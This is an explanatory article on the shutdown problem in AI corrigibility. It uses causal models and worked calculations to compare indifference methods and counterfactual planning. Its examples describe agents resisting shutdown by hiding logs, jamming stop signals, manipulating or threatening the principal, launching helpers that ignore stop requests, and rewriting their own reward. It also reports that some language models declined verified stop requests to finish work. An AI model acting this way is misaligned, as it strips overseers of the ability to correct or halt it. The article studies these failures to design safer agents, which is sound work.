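# Causal and counterfactual formulations of obeying a shutdown instruction

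## The shutdown problem and the causal notation used to state it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when a human tells it to, neither prevents nor provokes that order, and otherwise does its work competently. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the principal is the human who may ask it to stop. The problem is part of the study of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from outside, including shutdown.

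One family of proposed solutions uses causal models, which describe mathematically what causes what. Some of these proposals have the agent plan as if someone outside its influence had already fixed the principal's decision (causal indifference). Others require the agent to obey (obedience), to leave the principal able to request a stop whenever stopping would be better for her (vigilance), and to be safe to stop (caution). The problem has recently appeared in practice. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into half-finished programming tasks, and some current language models verified that the request was genuine but did not stop, citing unfinished work.

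### Why "stop if asked" is not enough

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction, and they ask at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
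3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. It may therefore create other agents only if those are corrigible too.

The instruction "do the task, and stop if asked" does not by itself secure the first item or imply the rest, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the agent maximises its expected score, finishing the task scores 10, and the principal will ask for a stop with probability 0.5. If the designer scores only the task, the agent ignores the request when it arrives, because stopping earns 0 and carrying on earns 10. The designer therefore adds a score c for stopping on request and a lower score for refusing. These scores settle what the agent does once the request has come, but not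 what it does beforehand.

Suppose the agent can make the request less likely, for example by hiding a worrying log file. Hiding the file cuts the probability of the request from 0.5 to 0.1 and lowers the value of the finished task from 10 to 9. If the agent leaves the file visible, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, or 5 + 0.5c. If it hides the file, its expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, or 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher whenever c is below 7.75.

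If the agent can also alarm the principal on purpose, it can raise the probability to 0.9 for the same penalty, with an expected score of 0.9 + 0.9c. This beats leaving her alone whenever c is above 10.25. Between the two thresholds the agent leaves her alone, but only because the penalty for interfering is large. If the penalty falls from 1 to 0.1, it leaves her alone only when c is between 9.775 and 10.025.

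Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both claims. For any action that makes the shutdown request less likely, a low enough payoff for shutdown makes the agent prefer that action, even if it otherwise sets back the agent's goals. A high enough payoff does the same for any such action that makes the request more likely. They regard the high payoff as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get somebody else to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which defends agents that aim at their own shutdown, rates the problem as less serious and notes that an agent with access to its off-button would simply push it. That is true, but Soares and colleagues were worried about agents without such access.

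Forbidding the bad options one by one does not help much either. Soares and colleagues consider penalties for actions such as deceiving the principal, blocking the button, and building helpers that have no button. The agent would still benefit if the principal had false beliefs, so under each penalty it has a reason to look for ways of influencing her that the penalty's wording does not cover. They argue that building a system that runs this search is a mistake, even if the search is bound to fail.

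Elliott Thornley has proved a more general theorem, which Thorstad (2026) restates and examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent the press or cause it. Under six assumptions about its preferences and foresight, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to follow when the button stays unpressed, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects to follow a press. One of the assumptions is that the agent does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad observes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He adds that an agent's goals might include respect for human preferences, in which case staying switched on need not serve its goals as a whole. This possibility is a fair limit on predictions about real systems, but it does less to ease the design problem,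 because a designer who writes "do the task, and stop if asked" has not given the agent that respect by doing so.

Soares and colleagues also drew up a stricter list of five demands for agents that maximise a score. The score must (1) reward stopping once somebody has pressed the button, (2) give no incentive to prevent the press, (3) give no incentive to cause it, (4) reward building other agents only so far as those agents also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise reward the original task. They knew of no score that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further with a proposition that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five across a class of problems in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or overwrite its own reward.

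Designers can still change something other than the reward, such as the model of the world in which the agent evaluates its plans, or the constraints those plans must satisfy. Soares and colleagues suggested that some of the faults they had found might be repaired if the agent reasoned counterfactually instead of from what it expects to observe. Explaining what that means requires a notation for causal relationships.

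### Decisions, causes and values in one diagram

The problem is usually stated with a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses to work out what a design gives an agent reason to do. The diagram is a graph with one node for each variable, arrows from causes to effects, and no cycles. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. A value node stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximize, and no arrows leave it. Every other variable is a chance node, such as the state of a machine, the principal's mood, or whether she asks for a stop. Arrows into chance and value nodes represent causal influence, while arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent can see when it chooses, called its observations.

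Each chance or value node in the diagram has a function that computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and from a random term of its own. A decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy, which is a rule that assigns a choice to every possible set of observations. Once the policy is in place, every variable has a function and the diagram becomes a structural causal model. We can then calculate the probability of any event in the diagram and the expected score of the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

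Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state the shutdown problem in these terms. Their general version is any model with one agent and two decisions that contains the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

where each arrow may stand for a chain of intermediate steps, and where the diagram may hold any number of further variables. D1 is what the agent does before the principal decides. H is her stop request, with H=0 for "shut down" and H=1 for "carry on". D2 is what the agent does in response. S records whether the agent has in fact shut down, with S=0 for "stopped". U is the principal's utility, which may differ from the score that the designers gave the agent; if the two always agreed, there would be much less need for a stop request.

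Of the three failures from the arithmetic, blocking and provoking both occur along the path's arrow from D1 to H, and ignoring occurs at D2.

Carey and Everitt distinguish D2, the choice to obey, from S, the shutdown itself, for two reasons. First, an agent may choose to obey and yet fail to stop, because at D1 it built or launched other agents that do not respond to the request. S covers these created agents too, so S=0 only if they have also stopped. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If that software ignores the shutdown button, the machines will keep moving even after the agent halts itself. Second, an agent may stop without choosing to obey, because the principal may pull the plug. H then leads directly to S=0, whatever the agent chooses at D2.

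The model also simplifies by including only one request with two possible values, whereas a real principal might issue many corrections over months. Carey and Everitt defend this by arguing that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and that one can treat a longer interaction as a series of single-request interactions. They also treat H as a chance node that can have any function, so the principal need not be rational.

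It is harder to say what should count as shutdown (S=0). The answer is easy for a program on a single computer. But Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should drop the controls at once, endangering people nearby, or spend days taking the structure down, which would require part of the agent to stay active. The variable S represents whether the agent shuts down, but it doesn't specify which of these behaviors counts as shutting down.

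### Observing a request and setting one

Much of what follows turns on the difference between learning that H=0 and making it so. Suppose that a machine has a fault with probability 0.2, and that the principal asks the agent to stop exactly when she sees the fault, which she never misses. An agent that receives a stop request can then be sure that the machine is faulty. The probability of a fault together with a request is 0.2, the probability of a request is also 0.2, and so

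P(fault | H=0) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

Now suppose that a technician triggers the request in order to test the line. The request no longer depends on the fault, and it carries no news about the machine:

P(fault | do(H=0)) = 0.2.

The expression do(H=0) denotes an intervention that replaces the function for H with the constant 0 and leaves every other function unchanged, so H no longer depends on its usual causes. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) illustrates this with the example of a lawn. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas transplanting healthy grass leaves it at 0.5.

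An intervention on a variable still has its ordinary effects on downstream variables. If the agent stops on every request, then P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, which is the formal definition of obedience. This definition covers even requests that the principal would never make of her own accord, such as a request to stop when the machine is working properly.

The distinction also affects how an agent plans for the case where it is allowed to continue. If it conditions on H=1, it will treat the machine as certainly sound, because in this example the principal lets the agent continue only when there is no fault. Under do(H=1), the probability of a fault stays at 0.2.

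A subscript marks the value that a variable would have taken under an intervention, so U_{S=0} is the principal's utility had the agent stopped, whatever it actually did. Suppose that if the agent keeps running, her utility is 4 when the machine is sound and −10 when it is faulty. If the agent stops, her utility is 0 when the machine is sound and −1 when it is faulty, since somebody must still do the repair. When the machine is faulty and the agent refuses to stop, U is −10 and U_{S=0} is −1, so the refusal lowers her utility by 9.

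Averaged over sound and faulty machines, the expected value of U_{S=0} is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. An estimate based only on the occasions when an obedient agent really stops would be −1, five times as bad, because the agent stops only when there is a fault, and her utility is then −1. Vigilance and caution both use U_{S=0} because records of past stops mix the effect of stopping with the effect of whatever prompted it.

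### Influence as a means to an end

The same notation gives a precise sense to the idea that an agent has a reason to work on its principal. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when the agent can use its influence on X to change its expected score. The definition imagines a split. Keep an optimal policy and all its other effects, but let X behave as it would have behaved under some alternative choice d. If there is a d for which the expected score changes, whichever optimal policy one began with, then the incentive is present. In symbols, with o for the agent's observations and with U now standing for the agent's own score, the condition is

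E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The log file example also applies here, with D1 as the decision, H as the variable X, and an agent that stops when the request comes. The agent can hide the file, at a penalty of 1, or leave the principal alone. If c is 0, hiding is optimal and scores 8.1. If the agent still hides the file and takes the penalty, but the principal's request behaves as if the agent had left her alone, the score drops to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the incentive is present.

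If c is 10, the agent leaves her alone and scores 10 however likely the request is, so it has no incentive to change that likelihood. If c is 9, the agent again leaves her alone and scores 9.5, but it would score 9.9 if the request became as unlikely as hiding makes it and hiding carried no penalty. It therefore has an incentive to make the request less likely, but doesn't act on it because the penalty for hiding outweighs the gain.

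The diagram alone is often enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a value node. A diagram allows the incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces it. Not every choice does, and the case of c = 10 has the path but lacks the incentive. The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

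One example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shape opinions. If the system is scored instead on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, there is no longer a causal path from the posts through the changed opinions to the score, and this removes the incentive.

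The shutdown problem has two decisions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Carey turns every decision but one into a chance node and runs the test on the resulting problem. If the test finds no path, there is no control incentive at the remaining decision in the original problem either. When D2 becomes a chance node and the agent's score replaces U, a path still runs from D1 through H to the score. An ordinary score-maximiser may therefore have an incentive to control the request, which is why several proposals delete the link from D1 to H in the model that the agent plans with.

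Removing this incentive does not remove the influence. The definition deliberately excludes side effects, and deleting an arrow from the agent's planning model does not remove the corresponding effect in the world. An agent with nothing to gain from the principal's silence may still write reports so long that she stops reading them and never learns of the fault that would have made her ask for a stop. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, state that a policy trained without the incentive may still affect the protected variable systematically. They add that, for the result to be safe, the variable must be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. Finding a natural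 behaviour that ends badly shows that a variable is not stable, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

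## Causal indifference: scoring plans as if the request were set from outside

Causal indifference is a rule for scoring an agent's plans that leaves out any influence the agent has on whether the principal asks it to stop. The designer supplies two rewards. The task reward, R^N, measures how well the agent does its ordinary work. The shutdown reward, R^S, is 0 if the agent has stopped and −k if it has not, where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. Carey and Everitt, who credit the method to the researcher Jessica Taylor, have the agent choose the policy π with the highest value of

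E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)].

The agent therefore evaluates every policy twice. It first supposes that something outside its influence has set the request to "carry on" and calculates the expected task reward. It then supposes that the request has been set to "stop", calculates the expected penalty for still running, and adds the two figures. Since a policy covers the response at D2 as well as the early choice at D1, the highest-scoring policy contains an instruction for each request. The agent uses the suppositions only to compare policies. When it acts, it sees the actual request and follows the matching instruction, so a stop request still stops it.

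The formula gives the two suppositions equal weight. This doesn't restrict the designer, who only has to choose k, because doubling k has the same effect as doubling the weight of the "stop" case. Carey and Everitt classify the method as a special case of a path-specific objective, which scores a plan after excluding its effects along chosen causal paths. Here, the excluded path is from D1 to H.

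### Four plans and their scores

Suppose that finishing the task gives a reward of 10, that the principal will ask the agent to stop with probability 0.3 if it leaves her alone, and that a request will stop it. An agent that only maximises task reward has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves her alone. If it can scare her out of asking by giving up 1 unit of reward, its expected reward is 10 − 1 = 9, so it will scare her.

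The causal agent scores the same two plans at 10 and 9. The figure of 0.3 appears in neither score, because under do(H=1) the request is "carry on" whatever the agent has done, and under do(H=0) the agent stops without penalty. Scaring the principal therefore only lowers the agent's score. An agent that gives up 1 point to provoke her into asking also scores 9.

Two further plans show where the protection ends.

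| Plan | Ordinary maximiser | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the principal alone | 7 | 10 |
| Scare her off, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the stop signal, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 − k |
| Talk to her in a way that adds 1 to the task reward and also dissuades her from asking | 11 | 11 |

Jamming the signal breaks the link between the principal's decision and the agent's response, without changing the decision itself. That link is downstream of H, so intervening on H does not restore it. Under do(H=0), an agent that has jammed the signal never receives the request, keeps running and loses k.

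The causal agent chooses the last plan because it adds one unit of task reward. The dissuasion does not affect the score. If another way of talking also added 1 but left the principal's judgement intact, it would score 11 too, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it. If the dissuasive talk added 1.01, the agent would choose it.

### Why the agent should not condition on the request

An older method, utility indifference, pays the agent compensation when the principal asks it to stop. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that switches from one goal to another when somebody presses a switch, wants to preserve the switch, and has no wish to influence the press. In the shutdown problem the agent receives R^N if the principal lets it carry on, and R^S + f if she asks it to stop, where the compensation is

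f = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0].

(The algorithm that Carey and Everitt print adds f to the task reward in its last line, but the cancellation requires the shutdown reward there.) The expected total is then

P(H=1) × E[R^N | H=1] + P(H=0) × (E[R^S | H=0] + f) = E[R^N | H=1].

The probability of a request no longer appears in the score, so the agent gains nothing merely by changing that probability. But the score still includes an average over the cases in which the principal happens not to ask, and the agent can improve this average by changing which cases those are.

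Suppose that a machine has a fault with probability 0.2. The agent's work is worth 0 if there is a fault and 10 otherwise, and the principal's request is initially independent of the fault. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to arrange for her to ask exactly when the fault occurs. If it does nothing, E[R^N | H=1] is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it makes the arrangement, the absence of a request guarantees that the machine has no fault, and the score is 10 − 1 = 9. The utility-indifferent agent therefore makes the arrangement, although this only turns the absence of a request into evidence of a working machine and doesn't make a fault any less likely. The principal's original reasons for asking also no longer affect what she does.

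Under do(H=1), the probability of a fault stays at 0.2 whether or not the agent gives up a unit. Doing nothing scores 8 and giving up the unit scores 7, so the causal agent keeps it.

By the same arithmetic, the causal agent won't put any effort into getting the principal to ask exactly when there is a fault, even though this could simply mean telling her about faults, which she might very much want. Carey and Everitt list this lack of incentive to inform the human properly among the method's failings.

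### A die in place of an intervention

An intervention is an operation on a model, and a designer may want a physical device with the same effect. In 2016 Taylor described a construction with a three-sided die that the agent cannot see. The die lands on *a* or *b*, each with a very small probability ε, and otherwise lands on blank. On *a*, a hidden mechanism keeps the shutdown button up even if someone pushes it. On *b*, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down by itself. On blank, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button is up or down but cannot see what put it there.

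The agent's score is then q times the task reward if the die shows *a*, (1 − q) times the shutdown reward if it shows *b*, and zero if it is blank. When q = 1/2, this is the causal objective multiplied by a small constant, which doesn't change the ranking of plans. With ε = 0.001, leaving the principal alone in the earlier example scores 0.005 and scaring her off scores 0.0045.

Physically pressing the button changes nothing in the cases used to score plans, so the agent has no reason to push the button or guard it. Until the time when the button may be pressed, the agent pursues an average of the two rewards. Then it looks at the button. If the button is up, only *a* can still bring a reward, so the agent pursues the task. If the button is down, only *b* can, so the agent shuts down. Taylor expected such an agent to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it had seen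 the button, because seeing it provides valuable information.

The weight q can be chosen freely. Setting it close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, because then almost only the "carry on" case counts. A related proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, instead sets the probability of a press to whatever the agent's policy produces, and requires that no other action would do better with that probability held fixed. In its example with four actions, no single action meets this requirement, because another would always score higher. The only solution is a random mixture of two actions that makes a press just likely enough to leave the agent indifferent between them. An agent following this rule may therefore have to choose at random, and the result affects whether the button is pressed.

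Taylor found two problems with the die, and both carry over to interventions in general.

The first is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the cases that count, the button's position has no connection with what the principal wants, and the agent will take bets that make sense only if this is true. Suppose she pushes the button with probability 0.3, and the agent is offered a bet in which it gives up 1 unit of task reward and receives 6 if she pushes and the button stays up. When the die shows *a*, the button always stays up, so the agent values the bet at 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 and takes it. In reality, with ε = 0.001, the button resists a push with probability 0.0003, and the bet loses 0.998 on average. Anyone with more conventional beliefs can keep offering the agent such bets.

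This problem may not be specific to the die. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* sets out two conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both. One, called the sane pure bets condition, constrains how the agent ranks actions that make shutdown equally probable. The other is a weak form of indifference to shutdown, which is necessary but not sufficient for robust indifference. The result suggests that making an agent indifferent to shutdown will introduce some flaw in how it bets.

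The same disbelief also makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose a crane can keep lifting a load or set it down shortly before the principal may press the shutdown button. If she lets the crane carry on, lifting is worth 10 and setting the load down is worth 6. If the crane must stop, the shutdown reward is −3 with the load in the air and 0 with the load on the ground. The causal score adds the two rewards, giving 10 − 3 = 7 for lifting and 6 + 0 = 6 for setting down, so the crane lifts. Now suppose the principal is visibly reaching for the button. A sensible operator would lower the load at once. The causal agent's scores are still 7 and 6, because it treats the request as set from outside and doesn't count her movement as evidence about it, so it keeps lifting. It would be better if the agent could use the warning without trying to influence the request, but the objective doesn't provide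 for this.

Taylor's second problem concerns what people do when a button fails. In the earlier example, leaving the principal alone scored 10 on the assumption that fixing the request at "carry on" really lets the agent finish. It may not if the intervention acts on the button and not on her wish to press it. She may push the button, find that nothing happens, and shut the agent down by other means, such as the bombs in Taylor's example. Suppose she tries the button with probability 0.3 and always resorts to other means when it fails, which reduces the task reward to 0. In the worlds where the button cannot go down, leaving her alone then scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. Manipulating her beforehand so that she doesn't resist takes 1 off the score, leaving 9. These are the same scores as the ordinary maximiser's, so the agent has the same reason to interfere.

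One could promise the agent that nobody will resist after a failed press. Taylor thought this was brittle and unrealistic, and attributed both problems to the agent disregarding nearly all of the real probability, which leaves it with strange beliefs about how the button and the people around it are related. Taylor thought a method without causal counterfactuals might be better, but was quite unsure whether one exists.

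### Events that the agent cannot rig

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address a more general version of this problem. They ask how to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. They call an event unriggable if, after any history of observations and actions, its probability is the same under every policy the agent might follow. A fair coin that the agent cannot touch is unriggable, but a stop request from the principal usually is not. Their method replaces the riggable event in the reward with an unriggable one.

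The running example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half of the attendees are old enough, and judging by looks is right two times in three. At the door the robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID, in which case it loses 1. A human also checks 1% of the attendees at random. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

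The designer wants the robot to decide by looks who gets a wristband at the door. Doing so earns 1/2 from drinks, because half of the people get wristbands, less 1/300 in expected penalties, for a total of 149/300. But giving everybody a wristband earns 99/100, because the robot sells a drink to nearly every customer and is penalised only when the customer is too young and the human checks, which happens once in 200 customers. A robot that maximises this reward therefore gives everybody a wristband.

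One remedy is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a policy counterfactual. The designer picks a default policy, here "always check ID", and rewards the robot for drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had followed that policy. That depends on whether the customer is old enough, which the robot cannot alter. Following the default would be expensive, but the robot only has to estimate what would have happened under it. For a stop request, a default might be "do nothing unusual before the principal decides", and the agent would stop if she would have asked under that default. The drawback is that her actual request then matters only as evidence about a hypothetical one, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is of no use when humans are to have real control in the actual world.

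Their causal counterfactual still bases the reward on what actually happens. It uses two unriggable events, each of which can happen only when its riggable counterpart does. In the example these are "the customer is old enough and a human checked" and "the customer is too young and a human checked". The drink reward is 1 for serving in the first case, −1 for serving in the second, and 0 for anyone no human has checked. The robot cannot affect a customer's age or the random choice of whom to check, so it cannot rig either event.

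At the bar, the robot still goes by the wristband. It learns of a human check only when the check corrects it, so any customer might have been checked, and the wristband is always right for checked customers. At the door, handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward from drinks. That reward is 1/200 whether the robot goes by looks or gives everybody a wristband, because the human makes sure the wristband is right in every case that counts. The penalty is 1/300 for going by looks and 1/200 for giving everybody a wristband, so going by looks scores higher, with a total of 1/600 against 0.

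The 1% of spot checks serve as the intervention here, as the two marked faces do in Taylor's die. In a small random fraction of cases, something outside the agent's control determines what happens. The agent cannot tell which cases these are, and only they carry the reward. An agent built this way therefore has the same tendency to take bad bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin. An agent whose reward is fixed at some constant whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would, because the bet cannot change its reward if the coin lands heads. They use this equivalence deliberately to make a robot act as if a human always checked.

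They also discuss using compensation, as utility indifference does, to move an agent smoothly from one reward to another. They concede that this isn't stable. An agent that deleted the compensation from its own reward would expect neither to gain nor to lose, so its goal gives it no reason to protect the mechanism. This falls short of Arbital's standard, on which the agent should want to keep its switch. They suggest shifting the compensation very slightly, so that the agent would expect to lose a little by deleting it, while its behaviour would probably stay the same.

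Armstrong and O'Rourke favor all these methods because a designer can apply them to a reward too complicated for anyone to understand, and because the resulting indifference persists however capable the agent becomes. They assume, however, that the agent plans with a true model of the world. If its model is wrong, the designer must carry out the construction in the agent's model, because the agent could plan to rig an event that it wrongly believes it can influence.

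### What the guarantees assume

Indifference is only a means to what the designer wants, which is obedience, vigilance and caution together. Carey and Everitt call this combination shutdown instructability. They prove one proposition about each of the two methods, under different assumptions.

For utility indifference they need four conditions:

1. Every policy whose early choice maximises E[R^N | H=1] ensures vigilance.
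2. After every such early choice, the agent still has some response at D2 that stops it whenever the principal actually asks.
3. Under every policy, both requests have a probability above zero.
4. Every policy is cautious, so that stopping the agent never leaves the principal below the neutral level in expectation.

Given these conditions, some value of k yields a policy that is *weakly* instructable. It is only weakly so because the agent is guaranteed to stop on requests the principal actually makes, but may not obey requests she would never make of her own accord.

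Under causal indifference, some value of k yields full instructability if two conditions hold: every optimal policy ensures vigilance and is cautious once k is large enough, and at least one obedient policy exists. The third condition is not needed, even for requests that never occur, because one can intervene to bring about a request that has probability zero but cannot condition on it.

Both propositions assume that indifference will leave the principal vigilant, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption. A designer would most like to have this assumption proved. The propositions show only that a suitable penalty ensures obedience if the principal remains vigilant.

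The advantage of the causal version is clearest when the agent can create other agents. Suppose that at D1 the agent can launch a helper that adds 3 to the task reward of 10 but ignores stop requests. The utility-indifferent agent makes its early choice as if no request could come, so it compares 13 with 10 and launches the helper. If the request then comes, the agent can halt itself but not the helper, so S stays at 1 and the shutdown reward is −k. Raising k does not help, because the compensation is 13 − (−k) = 13 + k, which cancels the penalty and keeps the expected total at 13 for any k. This case breaks the second condition, because the highest-scoring early choice leaves the agent no way to obey.

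The causal agent scores the launch at 13 − k and declines it for any k above 3. If it could instead launch a helper that adds 2.5 and stops on request, it would score that launch at 12.5 and go ahead. So it has a reason to build helpers that obey and, similarly, to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down. A utility-indifferent agent would let such equipment decay if maintaining it lowered its score even slightly.

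The penalty prevents disobedience only if it is large enough. If the helper ignores requests only one time in ten, launching it scores 13 − 0.1k, so k must exceed 30 to make launching worse than doing without, which scores 10. Carey and Everitt's proof uses a larger bound, requiring k to exceed twice the best attainable task reward divided by the probability that the disobedient policy fails to stop, which here is 2 × 13 / 0.1 = 260. (Strictly, the proof should use the largest absolute task reward of any policy, in case every obedient policy does very badly at the task.) The right k therefore depends on everything the agent might be able to do. If the designer sets k to 260 and the agent later finds an equally unreliable helper that adds 500, launching it scores 510 − 26 = 484, still against 10 for doing without. A fixed penalty fails where the agent has most to gain from disobedience, and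 these may well be the cases in which the principal most needs to be able to stop it.

### A manipulation that indifference permits

No value of k compensates for a failure of the bridging assumption. Carey and Everitt show this with an example in which both methods fail. The principal is equally likely to want the agent to run (L=1) or to stop (L=0). If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for a stop exactly when she wants one. If the agent manipulates her (D1=1), she fails to ask for a stop she wants when a fair coin, ε, comes up 1. The agent's task reward is 1 for running, plus a bonus γ > 0 for manipulating her. Its shutdown reward is −1 if it keeps running, weighted by a positive constant β.

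The formulas in the paper's figure do not match this description, and Carey's thesis reprints them unchanged. The figure has H = l ∧ (d1 ∨ ε), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". On that formula a manipulated principal always reports her wish correctly, while one whom the agent leaves alone does so only some of the time. The figure also gives her utility as s(3l − 4), where s is 1 if the agent runs. This is −1 even when she wants the agent to run, so she would be wrong ever to let it carry on. Exchanging the two logical symbols, and exchanging the 3 and the 4, gives

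H = l ∨ (d1 ∧ ε) and U = s(4l − 3),

which fits the description. Running the agent is now worth 1 to her when she wants it to run and −3 when she does not, and stopping it is worth 0.

An agent that leaves her alone and obeys runs only when she wants it to, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that manipulates her and obeys also runs in the quarter of cases where she wanted it to stop but failed to ask, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25. This matches the −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report, and it is worse than the 0 she would get from an agent that always shut down. With the printed payoffs, and a principal who behaves as described, the two results would be −0.5 and −1.5, so even the agent that leaves her alone would do her harm.

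Both kinds of indifferent agent choose to manipulate the human. The utility-indifferent agent compares E[R^N | H=1], which is 1 + γ with manipulation and 1 without. The causal agent's scores are the same, because it stops under do(H=0) and the shutdown term is zero. (The paper gives the maximum as γ + 1 + β, but the shutdown reward in its formula is never positive.) Both agents manipulate her for the bonus that manipulation itself brings, not to stay switched on. A chatbot's flattery might similarly improve its ratings while also lulling its users. The damage to the human's judgement is a side effect that the score omits by design.

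The bonus can be arbitrarily small. With γ = 0.01, the agent gains 0.01 and the principal loses 0.75. A heavier penalty for ignoring her would change nothing, because the agent already stops every time she asks.

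## Planning in an edited model of the world

A causally indifferent agent supposes something false about one variable, the stop request, while it compares plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), by the systems architect Koen Holtman, develops this into a general method for agents that learn. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at solving any kind of problem.) The agent learns the most accurate model of the world it can. It then plans in a copy of that model that its designer has altered, and performs the resulting action in the real world.

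### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman describes each agent with two causal diagrams. One of them, the learning world, represents where the agent really acts. At every time step it contains the environment's state, an action, and a record of all the states and actions so far. Both the state and the record have arrows into the action, because the agent's choice depends on what it sees and on what it has learned. A machine learning system uses the record to build a function L that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.

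The planning world exists only as a calculation inside the agent. It begins with the current state, uses L to generate later states, and attaches a reward to each step. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected total reward in the planning world, then takes that policy's first action in the real world. At the next time step, it builds a new planning world from the new state and the updated L.

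Holtman calls an agent a factual planner if its planning world is its unaltered best forecast, and a counterfactual planner if that world has been altered. The simplest alteration removes everything after the next N steps, so the agent assigns no value to plans that extend further, even though it will go on acting indefinitely.

Separating the two worlds also answers a common objection that an intelligent enough agent will notice that its stop button limits its reward and remove the button. The reward appears only in the planning world. If the button does nothing there, better planning gives the agent no additional reason to remove it.

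### A stop button missing from the plan

Holtman's safety interlock adds a node to the learning world at each step for the agent's operating mode, either "go" or "stop". The mode switches to "stop" if somebody presses the stop button, the agent exceeds a fixed running time, or the expected total reward in the planning world rises above a ceiling. The switch is permanent, and the agent does nothing from then on. The ceiling guards against a sudden growth in the agent's power that would leave people no time to reach the button.

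The planning world has no mode nodes, so pressing the button there moves it but doesn't affect what the agent can do next. Suppose the agent can earn 10 in each of ten steps, and the principal will press the button after the fourth. A factual planner expects 40 if it leaves the button alone and 9 × 10 = 90 if it spends the first step disabling it, so it disables the button. In the edited planning world, leaving the button alone scores 100 and disabling it scores 90.

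When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent stops because a fixed rule overrides the planner. The plan includes no penalty for disobedience, unlike in causal indifference, where it does.

Holtman claims only to have removed the direct incentive to resist the button. An agent that earns reward for making paperclips might consider threatening people until they help it make more. If L predicts human behaviour well, the planning world will show that threats work better once the agent has blocked access to the button, because people there would still try to press it. The people overseeing the real agent must therefore watch for attempts to block access and reach the button first. If people in the planning world would also always reach it first, the agent has no such incentive to block access. If the agent expects the threats to produce a very large reward, the ceiling on expected reward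 may stop the agent before it starts making them.

### A reward function that people can change

People are unlikely to write a good reward function at the first attempt, so Holtman also designs an agent with an input terminal through which they can replace the reward function. In one example, the owners want to make people happy and begin by rewarding the agent for each smiling person. When the agent finds that it can use drugs to make people smile, they change the reward to count only smiling people who are not on such drugs. The terminal can also have an emergency button that sends in a previously written reward function for stopping.

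The learning world now divides the environment into the terminal's signal, I, and everything else, X. In a factual planning world, the reward function in the terminal at each step determines the reward for that step. This is dangerous. Suppose one action makes 10 paperclips, and another types in a reward function that assigns a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. The second action yields no reward immediately but an enormous reward one step later, so the agent chooses it. The agent would also fight anybody guarding the terminal, even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

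The edit reroutes arrows so that, in the counterfactual planning world, the reward at every step depends on the signal at the start, I₀, and no arrow leads from a later signal to any reward or action. Over two steps, with the second step's reward multiplied by 0.9, making paperclips twice scores 10 + 9 = 19. Typing in the huge reward function and then making paperclips scores 0 + 9 = 9, because the plan still uses the original function. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to control the terminal. It still accepts corrections, because after the function changes in the real world, the agent builds its next planning world with the new function as I₀.

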